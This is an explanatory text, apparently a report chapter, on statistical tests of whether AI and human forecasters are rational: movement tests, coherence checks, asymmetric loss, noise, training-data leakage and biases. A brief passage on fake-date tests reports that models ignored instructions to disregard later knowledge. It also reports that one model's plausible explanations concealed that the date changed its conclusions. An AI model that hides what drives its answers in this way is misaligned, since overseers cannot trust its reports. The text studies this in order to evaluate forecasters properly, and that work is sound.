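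Yet both could be rational. The first might have read four opinion polls that happened to alternate. The second might be forecasting whether a company will release a model, which it will do only if the model passes ten checks in a row. Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%. Each pass raises the forecast a little, and a single failure drops it to zero. With suitable odds at each check, the forecast climbs in equal steps to 100% in half of all cases, with a movement of 0.025. In the other half, it falls to zero from somewhere between 50% and 95%, with an average movement of 0.475. The average over all cases is 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty. A path that climbs to 100% shows too little movement on its own because the large movements all occur in the paths that fail.

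A single path can therefore count against a forecaster only if its movement is very large. For a rational forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, movement must average 0.25. Movement is never negative, so if it exceeded 5 more than one time in twenty, the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin tighten this limit to about 2.07 and suspect that the true one is near 1.3. The zigzag above would need more than 200 swings to reach 2.07. There is no corresponding lower limit, because a rational path can move arbitrarily little.

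Analysts pool many questions and test whether the average difference between movement and reduction in uncertainty is zero. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3 across the data, which corresponds to about a dozen resolved questions that started at 50%. They also report the ratio of movement to reduction, where 1.2 means 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

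They found exactly that ratio in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014, in which 3,408 volunteers made 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events. The excess was statistically significant. It was also partly a personal trait, since people who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.05. An algorithm that estimates each team's chances during baseball games had a ratio of 0.93, which means its forecasts moved slightly too little, so an automated forecaster can also fail the test, and in the opposite direction.

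For some faults, the movement test is much more sensitive than a regression on past revisions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave every piece of evidence about a fifth too much weight. With 100 questions, the movement test detected the fault 62% of the time, while a test based on the previous revision detected it 14% of the time. The movement test also doesn't require forecasts at regular intervals, which is useful for agents that people consult only occasionally.

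The movement test, however, barely detects a wrong starting point. When the simulated forecasters updated correctly but began at 60% instead of 50%, it rejected them about as rarely as it rejected rational ones. The simple test for drift rejected them 52% of the time, because forecasters who start too high revise downward on average as they learn. If an AI forecaster may be too optimistic, it therefore helps to check the average revision as well as the amount of movement.

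To test forecasts of a date or a quantity, an analyst also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was each time. The equivalent rule is that squared changes in the expected date or quantity should on average equal the fall in the variance of the forecaster's probability distribution. If a forecaster expects a certain AI capability in 2031, then in 2035, then in 2030, the dates alone don't show whether the swings are excessive.

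The main difficulty in using the test on language models is noise. If each reading of an agent's probability contains independent noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points, every step adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement on average. Over 100 daily readings this adds about 0.5, twice the average total movement of a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and ends at certainty. Random variation in an agent's answers is a defect for its users, but it differs from overreacting to news.

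Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such noise in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, which tested five language models on laboratory-style searches. At each step, a model proposed a batch of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals, and then saw the results. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability it gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. Movement in these estimates exceeded the reduction in uncertainty for every type of prompt, and the first results moved them about three times as much as later results did. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data. This is a formal test of rationality, but it relies on beliefs that another model inferred, and the task is quite unlike forecasting the news.

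### Probabilities that do not fit together

Tests on revisions need at least two forecasts of the same event, made at different times. Coherence tests need only one day's forecasts, provided that some of the events are logically related. If an agent gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030 and a 35% chance that it will do so by 2032, we already know that at least one of the numbers is wrong, because passing by 2030 also counts as passing by 2032.

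The standard way to measure such conflicts is to imagine a bettor who trades contracts with the forecaster. Each contract pays 1 if a given event happens, and the forecaster will buy or sell it at the probability it gave that event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of two events must happen and the forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The bettor sells the forecaster both contracts for a total of 1.1 and later pays out 1, making a profit of 0.1 whichever event happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster's probabilities allow no Dutch book if and only if they are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

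Paleka and colleagues built the first large test of this kind for LLM forecasters. They took questions from Metaculus, Manifold and news articles, and had a model turn them into related sets, such as a question and its opposite. They put each question separately to forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. A forecaster failed on a set if its probabilities conflicted at least as badly as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows five of the ten checks, with results for the Metaculus and Manifold questions. The last column gives the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score.

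| Check | Rule | Sets that o1-mini failed | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | Same question reworded, same probability | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 |

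The last rule is another form of the martingale property. A tester asks the forecaster today how it would answer if B turned out true and if B turned out false, then checks that the average of those two answers equals its current forecast. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models available in 2024, failed this test nearly half the time.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a stricter test on fifteen newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee from all of a model's answers together, rather than checking selected rules one by one. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they gave each model 60 days of the stock's returns, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that one can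 form from those ranges. They asked every question in a fresh session.

In one set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A bettor who buys the first two contracts and sells the third makes 0.033 whatever happens, or 0.011 per unit staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

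Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a remark from the user about having had coffee that morning. A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects, and the worst of these additions raised the profit about tenfold. Adding a news headline about the company also made the answers less coherent, although it gave the model more information. Averaging five runs helped little because 95% of the answers were the same in all five, so randomness was not the main cause of this model's incoherence.

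Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues found a similar result in October 2026 with related questions built from ForecastBench. In separate chats, their three models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 broke a rule in only one case out of 30. These models can apply the laws of probability to answers in the same chat, but their separate answers do not come from one stable set of beliefs. If staff in a government department put related questions to an agent in different sessions, they may get numbers that cannot all be right, and a coherence test run in a single chat would not reveal the problem.

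### Does coherence predict accuracy?

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across fifteen models. Paleka and colleagues combined their ten checks in two ways and found correlations with the Brier score of 0.62 and 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites, and of 0.49 and 0.66 on questions from news articles. Part of this correlation arises because more capable models do better on both measures. But errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had lower correlations with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, so coherence provides some information about accuracy beyond what general ability does.

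The figure of 0.91 warrants caution. The models' Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, and Andrews and Sarkar could tell statistically which model was more accurate in only 32 of the 105 pairs. Some of the models had also finished training after the dates in question and may have known the outcomes. The individual checks vary in how well they indicate accuracy. On questions from news articles, the forecasters that did worse on negation were slightly more accurate.

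Making a forecaster more coherent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the bettor's profit. The system became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, and a forecaster who is certain of a single absurd outcome satisfies every rule. A forecaster that expects every AI milestone two years too early can also have coherent probabilities. Coherence checks are therefore useful for comparing models and finding answers that cannot be right, but they do not measure the direction of a forecaster's bias.

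Researchers don't yet know whether the link between coherence and accuracy extends to long-range forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. Nobody can yet compare those answers with outcomes. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. When the questions have resolved, researchers can check whether the forecasters that were more coherent in 2024 were also more accurate about events four years away.

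## When does a test give the wrong verdict?

Every test of rationality also tests other assumptions. The regressions and revision tests described so far assume that the stated number is the forecaster's honest average expectation, contains no random noise, and was given before the outcome was available. If any of these assumptions is false, a rational forecaster can fail the test and a poor one can pass it.

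### When one kind of error costs more

Suppose a government uses an agent to warn it of cyberattacks, and a forecast that is too low costs it four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Economists call this an asymmetric loss. A simple version is

loss = w × error² if the error is positive, (1 − w) × error² if it is negative

With w = 0.5, both directions count equally, as in the Brier score. In the example, w is 0.8. If an attack has a true chance of p, the average loss from a forecast f is

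w × p × (1 − f)² + (1 − w) × (1 − p) × f²

and the loss is smallest when

f/(1 − f) = [w/(1 − w)] × [p/(1 − p)]

The best forecast is therefore the true odds multiplied by the cost ratio. An attack with a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by four makes them even, so the agent should report 50%. Over many such forecasts, its average error will be −0.30. With enough data, it will fail any test for bias, even though it used its information perfectly and served its user well. Anyone who knows the cost ratio can recover the 20% by dividing the reported odds by four.

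Outsiders rarely know the ratio of a forecaster's losses from overprediction and underprediction. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) instead looked for the loss function that would make the observed forecasts rational. Some ratio can nearly always explain a single average error, so bias alone can't refute a forecaster who claims to lose more from errors in one direction. The claim becomes testable when the same ratio has to explain several facts at once.

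For agents A and B from the earlier example, dividing the odds of each forecast by the observed odds of the events gives the loss ratio that would justify that forecast.

| Agent | Lowest forecasts | Middle forecasts | Highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.1 |

A single ratio of 1.7 fits agent A well. It implies that events happen 13%, 37% and 70% of the time in the three groups, close to the observed rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Agent A may simply give more weight to errors when an event happens than when it doesn't. No single ratio fits agent B even roughly, so unequal weights cannot explain its overconfidence.

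Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied this idea to 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American economists. Ninety of them had forecast output growth too low on average. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test, which assumes that errors in either direction are equally bad, rejected rationality for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level. When Elliott and colleagues dropped that assumption, the number fell to seven with one set of explanatory variables and five with another, about what chance would produce. A modest asymmetry was enough. Most estimates of w lay between 0.3 and 0.5, and a w of 0.4 means that forecasting too high is 1.5 times as bad as an equally large error in the other direction.

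This shows that the bias could be explained by forecasters treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, but not that this was the cause. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test often misses real inefficiency in samples this small. They also looked at a smaller survey that lists forecasters' employers. Assuming that errors in both directions were equally bad, they rejected rationality for none of six academics, one of twelve industry economists and six of fifteen bank economists. One would expect this pattern if forecasters were influenced by which errors were worse for their employers, although 33 people are too few to settle it.

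Language models can also favor one kind of error without being told to. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet which month's economic statistics were the latest available on a given day. The model cited an out-of-date month more often than one not yet published, and its written reasoning sometimes described the answer as conservative. They then told it to name the newer month whenever it was at least 51% sure. Its answers became more accurate for construction spending but less accurate for consumer prices. An instruction about how to weigh the two kinds of error can therefore change a model's apparent bias.

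A company may gain more from a bold prediction that comes true than it loses from one that fails. If the dates it predicts are repeatedly too early, a tester can conclude that the predictions are biased and that users should correct them, but not that the company's leaders misjudge the technology. To rule out unequal gains and losses as the explanation, the tester would need predictions with probabilities attached, on several subjects, and would have to show that no single ratio of gains to losses fits them all.

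### When forecasters compete for attention

A forecaster's reward can also depend on what other forecasters predict. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who earn money for accuracy and for publicity. Everyone who forecasts the right number shares a fixed amount of publicity.

Imagine ten companies predicting the year in which AI will pass some test. They all agree that the chances are 20% for 2027, 50% for 2028 and 30% for 2029, and they care only about publicity, which is split equally among the companies that name the right year. If all ten say 2028, each can expect 5% of the publicity (a 50% chance of a tenth). A company that switches to 2029 can expect 30%, because no other company has chosen that year. Companies keep switching until two say 2027, five say 2028 and three say 2029, when each can expect 10%. The predictions now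 have the same spread as the probabilities, even though all ten companies agree on those probabilities.

If accuracy also matters, the predictions move closer to the average expectation. Laster and colleagues found support for this in twenty years of growth forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, tended to stray furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest. Laster and colleagues also note that the business press celebrates the year's best forecaster but has little reason to publicize the worst, so forecasters risk little by making bold forecasts.

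Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Suppose clients assume forecasts are honest and use them to infer the forecaster's private evidence. The forecaster looks most able if that evidence seems to have matched the outcome exactly. But its best guess of the outcome is less extreme than its evidence, because the guess also reflects what everybody already knows. The forecaster therefore has a reason to report something closer to the common view than its best guess. Once clients realize this, the forecasts become vague instead. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, contests and bias in one model and illustrate how to estimate it from data.

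These motives produce the same statistical patterns as errors of judgement. A forecaster who exaggerates their differences from the consensus tends to have a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope below 1 and a negative Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope, as if they had overreacted. Staying close to the consensus tends to have the opposite effects. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* considers strategic motives as one possible explanation for why individual economists revise their forecasts too much while their average forecast moves too little.

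When companies gain from bold predictions, competition for attention pushes some to predict early dates and others late ones. This can explain why one company is always early, but not why a whole industry is. If most AI developers' predictions missed in the same direction, a tester would have to consider whether the developers all lose more from missing in the other direction, had the same bad luck or were sincerely optimistic. Evidence of what a company privately expects, such as its hiring plans or contract terms, would help to separate these explanations.

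### Why most forecasts with deadlines fall

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, and the question is whether it will happen within 12 months. A rational forecaster starts at 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the first month is quiet, eleven remain and the forecast falls to 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Anyone could have predicted this fall with 95% confidence. In the other 5% of cases the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%, so the average of next month's forecasts is

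0.95 × 43.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 46.0%

The expected future forecast equals today's forecast, as the martingale property requires. This property constrains the average revision but not how often forecasts rise or fall. In the 54% of cases where the event never happens, a rational forecast falls every month until it reaches zero.

A tester who counts falls and rises will therefore wrongly judge good forecasters irrational. Testing the average revision is correct in principle, but a small sample may contain none of the rare jumps. If an analyst follows 20 independent questions of this kind for one month, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. All 20 forecasts then fall by the same 2.8 points, so the estimated standard error is zero and a t-test appears to reject rationality with complete certainty. Removing questions from the data once the event has happened also removes the upward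 jumps, which causes the same false result in samples of any size.

Skew also occurs without a deadline. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election should expect the next piece of news to favour that candidate more often than not. The forecast might have a two-in-three chance of rising to 63% and otherwise fall to 54%, which again averages 60%. Estimated arrival dates are also skewed, because they move a little later in every month when nothing happens.

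### Noise that looks like overreaction

An LLM that answers the same question twice often gives two different probabilities. This randomness can make a model seem to overreact even if its forecasts are rational on average. Let F₀ and F₁ be the rational forecasts before and after some news, and let u₀ and u₁ be the noise in the stated ones. Then

revision = (F₁ − F₀) + u₁ − u₀

error = (outcome − F₁) − u₁

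The noise in the new forecast, u₁, enters the revision with a plus sign and the error with a minus sign. When it happens to be positive, the forecast has risen too far and the error is too low, so the two quantities are negatively related. If V is the variance of the real revisions and σ² the variance of the noise, the Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope is

b = −σ²/(V + 2σ²)

Suppose the standard deviation is ten percentage points for real revisions and five for the noise. The slope is then −0.0025/0.015, or −0.17, the same as for a forecaster that overreacts to news by 20%. In weeks with almost no news, the variance of real revisions is close to zero and the slope approaches −0.5.

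Averaging several runs on each date reduces the problem, because the average of n independent runs has a noise variance of σ²/n. With ten runs, the false slope in the example shrinks to −0.02. The analyst can instead calculate the revision from one set of runs and the error from another. The false slope then disappears because the two quantities share no noise, though any real slope will still look somewhat closer to zero than it is.

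The same noise has little effect on a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which uses the level of the forecasts. If probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, noise of five points lowers the slope only from 1 to 0.97. Noise affects revisions more because they are usually much smaller than the differences between questions.

Averaging a model's answers reduces random variation more than lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Crane and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past rates of American economic growth. At the usual temperature, the answers for a given quarter had a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. At a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness in simple models, the standard deviation was 0.76. Averaging ten answers at the usual temperature would lower it to about 0.25.

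Averaging removes only the differences between runs on the same day. If the tester rewords the prompt between two dates, every run may shift in the same direction, and the shift will look like a response to news.

### When the model already knows the answer

Leakage can make a poor forecaster look good because a model that saw the outcome in its training data can recall it instead of forecasting it. Even partial recall can hide overconfidence. Agent B was overconfident, with a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope of 0.67. If it had partly remembered the answers, so that each forecast was 70% its own estimate and 30% the true outcome, its slope would have risen to 1.01 and it would no longer have looked overconfident. Its average error would have shrunk only from −0.10 to −0.07, so leakage can distort some tests more than others.

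Researchers often try to prevent leakage by instructing the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models follow this instruction in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave a model the current American interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt might give today's date as 15 May 2005, while another gave the same figures but the date 15 February 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from those figures. A model that followed this instruction would use the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution.

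Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, asking separately for forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and growth and collecting 100 answers to each prompt. They used three openly available models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, every model's forecasts were lower under the real date than under the fake one, usually because the model interpreted the same numbers as the start of a recession.

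The models' explanations did not always reveal the problem. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events from after the permitted date. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a plausible argument based only on the supplied figures, so a reviewer who read only the answer for 2008 would have seen nothing wrong, but it drew different conclusions from the same figures when the date was 2030.

In a second version of the test, the model could use everything known up to the real forecast date. All three models failed this version too. They may have drawn on later events, as Qwen3 did when it justified an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Or they may have used background knowledge that was available in 2008. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but it still makes a backtest misleading, because a model has much less background knowledge about the months after its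 training ended than about 2008. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors in recalling most economic series roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended.

A failed fake-date test doesn't prove leakage, since a model might respond to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing various future dates and found mostly smaller differences, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. Passing doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage either, because later knowledge could affect both forecasts equally. The experiment used one style of prompt and left out reasoning models. Its results are good grounds to distrust backtests that rely on telling a model to forget, but they don't measure how much leakage improves a score.

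The Federal Reserve study tested for leakage by asking Claude about past statistics. For each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 monthly series, collecting ten answers each time. For any one series, Claude seldom cited figures that had not yet been released. But on 20.2% of days, more than half of its answers for at least one series did so. A forecaster that follows many series at once would therefore often start from information that nobody had at the time.

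The values the model recalled were also contaminated by later data. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of growth and later revise it. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first estimate, a mix of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure best described the model's answers. They also found signs that surprises in the next quarter's growth influenced its recall of the current quarter. That evidence is weaker because it appeared only after they controlled for other growth figures and left out 2020.

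Even so, the model's simulated forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the professional survey, or somewhat better. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model's imperfect memory lets later information into its forecasts but also limits how well it can use that information. A believable score is therefore no evidence that a backtest is free of leakage. The safest remedy is to test a model on outcomes that became known after its release, but Eliseev and Seleznev note that few economic statistics have appeared since the latest models came out.

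### Tests too weak to find a fault

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real fault. Agent A's forecasts were ten points too high, and the mean-error test on 100 independent questions would detect a bias of that size about 68% of the time. If the questions are related and carry only as much information as 36 independent ones, the power falls to about 30%, so a forecaster with this bias would pass about 70% of the time.

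The table shows how many independent questions a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the 5% level, if the errors vary as much as agent A's.

| True bias | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 130 |
| 5 percentage points | 530 |
| 2 percentage points | 3,300 |

A report that finds "no significant bias" should state how large a bias its test could have detected. A test of a dozen closely related predictions by a chief executive may be able to detect only a very large bias.

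The standard test can also miss a forecaster's poor use of information when a bias offsets it. Elliott and colleagues show that this can happen when the forecaster treats errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, which biases the forecasts. If the difference is large enough, the test will almost never detect an inefficiency as large as 3.5 standard errors.

Testing more variables raises the chance of finding a real bias, but also the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who checks a rational forecaster's errors against 20 unrelated variables has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that an analyst should reject rationality only if the pattern also predicts errors in data not used to find it. Many published regressions on economists'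 forecasts did badly on this check, though biases in the average interest-rate forecast were among the exceptions. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to estimate the pattern on one set of questions and see whether correcting for it improves the forecasts on a later set.

### Questions that flatter the forecaster

The choice of questions can hide a forecaster's faults, however large the sample. A company that makes ten bold predictions and publicises only the one that came true will seem to have foresight. An agent that is allowed to decline questions can also seem better than it is by answering only the easy ones.

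A tester can also introduce a less obvious selection effect by scoring questions as soon as they resolve. Suppose many questions ask whether independent events will happen within 12 months, and each event has a 5% chance of happening per month. After six months, 26% of the questions have resolved Yes, and none has resolved No because that requires the full year. A rational forecaster would have started at 46%, the correct probability for the full year, but has an average error of +0.54 on the resolved questions, so those forecasts look far too low. A forecaster who gave every event a 95% chance has an average error of only +0.05 and looks nearly perfect, despite giving probabilities more than twice as high as they should have been. Questions about whether AI will reach some milestone by a given date often have this form, so scoring early will favour whoever expected the fastest progress.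 Scoring each group of questions only after its deadline removes this distortion.

### What a test of an AI forecaster must record

- The model version, its release date, the date its training data ended and the publication dates of any pages it retrieved.
- The full prompt, including anything it says about the cost of errors, and how the forecaster is scored or rewarded.
- The date of every forecast and the answer from every run, as well as the average.
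- The rule for choosing questions, fixed in advance, and every question it selected, including those the agent declined or that remain open.
- The source and date of each outcome, and whether later revisions to the data count.
- Which questions share a cause, and the smallest bias the test could reliably have detected.
- Every variable the analyst tried, and how well the resulting correction worked on new questions.

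## Do AI forecasters give probabilities that are too high or too low?

Tests of AI forecasters have produced conflicting results on whether their probabilities are too high or too low. In one test, three language models gave probabilities that were too high on Metaculus questions. In another, on scientific discoveries, half of the models leaned towards No. Results also conflict on whether models are too cautious or too confident. Much of the disagreement comes from how testers chose and worded the questions, and from whether they scored single forecasts or averages.

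A forecaster can be biased towards one answer, or it can keep its probabilities too close to 50%, and either fault can make its forecasts too high or too low on average. Suppose the true probabilities of a set of events average 30%, and a forecaster moves each one halfway towards 50%. Its forecasts average 40%, ten points too high, even though it isn't biased towards Yes. If the tester rewords every question as its opposite, the true probabilities average 70% and the forecasts average 60%, ten points too low. A forecaster biased towards Yes would give forecasts that are too high under both wordings.

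### A test on 568 Metaculus questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt gave each question's title and background and asked for a single number with no explanation. All three models overstated the probability of Yes.

| Forecaster | Average excess over outcomes | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions left after leakage check |
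|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.118 | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus community | – | 0.084 | 0.100 |

This is the mean-error test with the sign reversed, so the average errors are −0.118, −0.071 and −0.140. If the questions are independent, the t-statistics are about −6.8, −4.3 and −8.3. Even if dependence between questions made the variance 2.8 times as large, as in the earlier example, the t-statistic closest to zero would still be about −2.6, so the models were clearly biased on these questions.

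The test doesn't show why a model's probabilities are too high. A model that answers close to 50% because it knows little about the questions will be too high on average if most of the events don't happen. Spiro found that when the models gave about 50%, the events typically happened less than half the time, which fits both this explanation and a lean towards Yes. Asking each question in both wordings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

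The excess was about 7 percentage points for geopolitics and 25 for technology, though the technology figure comes from only 24 questions. Human forecasters were also 25 points too high on the 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but 8 points too low on the eight that resolved later. With so few questions, one or two surprises could account for the change.

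Because the models answered years after many of the events, they may have memorised some outcomes. Spiro removed 154 questions (27%) as probably leaked because all three models gave more than 95% to an event that happened, or less than 5% to one that didn't. This check misses questions whose outcomes only one or two models had memorised. It also removes only correct forecasts. If all three models sensibly gave 3% to each of 100 events and three of them happened, the check would delete the 97 good forecasts and keep the three bad ones. The scores in the last column therefore probably make the models look worse than they are. Leakage probably didn't cause the bias, because memorising an outcome moves the error towards zero.

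The community's Brier score was about half that of the best model, with or without the flagged questions. But Metaculus users could follow the news, while the models had only the question and its background, so the gap reflects differences in information as well as judgement.

### Do different models share the same bias?

Spiro also found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the flagged questions. The highest correlation was 0.82, between GPT-4o and Claude. Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise. By the earlier formula for dependent errors, three forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.77 contain as much information as about 1.2 independent ones.

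However, any two forecasters' errors on a question are calculated from the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. If two forecasters always answer 50%, both have errors of +0.5 when the event happens and −0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though their forecasts contain no information about which events will happen.

The effect is also large for forecasters who know something. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each receive a separate tip that is right 77% of the time. Each gives 77% when its tip points to Yes and 23% when it points to No. Both are calibrated, and they share no sources or bias. Their Brier scores are 0.177, close to the three models' average of 0.175. Yet their errors have a correlation of 0.71, because both errors are positive when the event happens and negative when it doesn't.

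For two equally accurate, calibrated forecasters whose evidence is independent once the outcome is known, the general formula is

error correlation = Brier score ÷ [r × (1 − r)]

where r is the share of events that happen. If 35% of events happen, two such forecasters with a Brier score of 0.175 would have an error correlation of 0.77, the same as Spiro's average. Since the three models were not calibrated, this is only a rough benchmark, but it shows that a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence of a shared bias.

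The formula also makes it harder to compare models with people. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds, but at the Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.084, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.37. Less accurate forecasters have more strongly correlated errors even when they work independently, so a fair comparison should use people and models of similar accuracy.

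The correlation of 0.77 also leaves out the one bias that the models clearly shared, which was a tendency to overstate the probability of Yes. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each model's average error, and that removes this bias.

A better test would start by correlating the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example with the tips, both correlations would be zero. A positive correlation could still mean that the models had made good use of the same evidence, such as an opinion poll. To test for a shared bias, the tester could estimate one model's predictable errors by subject or wording on some of the questions, then use those estimates to correct a second model's forecasts on the rest. If this made the second model more accurate, the models would share a bias, because the correction would not help if they had only missed the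 same unpredictable events.

Forecasters can share errors without sharing a bias, because backing the favourite is usually correct but favourites sometimes lose. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents predicted 104 football matches, and all four were wrong about eight. Every agent had backed the favourite in those eight matches, and the favourite lost four of them on penalties.

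Other evidence suggests that some of the similarity between models is real. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) records only whether each answer was right or wrong. On this measure, the two forecasters with separate tips would have a correlation of zero. Separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten runs were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, cites measurements on more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate models had the most correlated errors, even across companies. Shared outcomes alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because their effect shrinks as accuracy improves.

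Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoid the problem by comparing the models' probabilities rather than their errors. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. They then searched for the best combination of five forecasts from these four models and another model trained specially for forecasting. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best combination's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the other could largely replace it. These differences have no error bars, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact sizes.

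A government that consults several similar models may therefore gain less than it expects. Giving the models different evidence may help. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that when agents all read the same material, their errors become so similar that averaging their forecasts barely improves accuracy.

Shared errors would matter more if human forecasters copied them. Spiro looked for such copying in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the movement was no longer statistically significant once Spiro allowed for both the forecasts and the answers moving towards the truth (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so some copying remains possible.

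### Why do models lean towards No on scientific questions?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. A typical question was whether a method would achieve a particular result by a given month. The original questions came from published papers, and the correct answer was always Yes. Wu and colleagues also altered many of these questions, for example by adding a condition that the paper didn't support, and counted No as the correct answer to the altered versions.

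GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured Yes, DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three models favoured No. None of the six answered more than 52.6% of the questions correctly. Always answering No would have scored 57%, because 57% of the questions had been altered and the correct answer to those was No.

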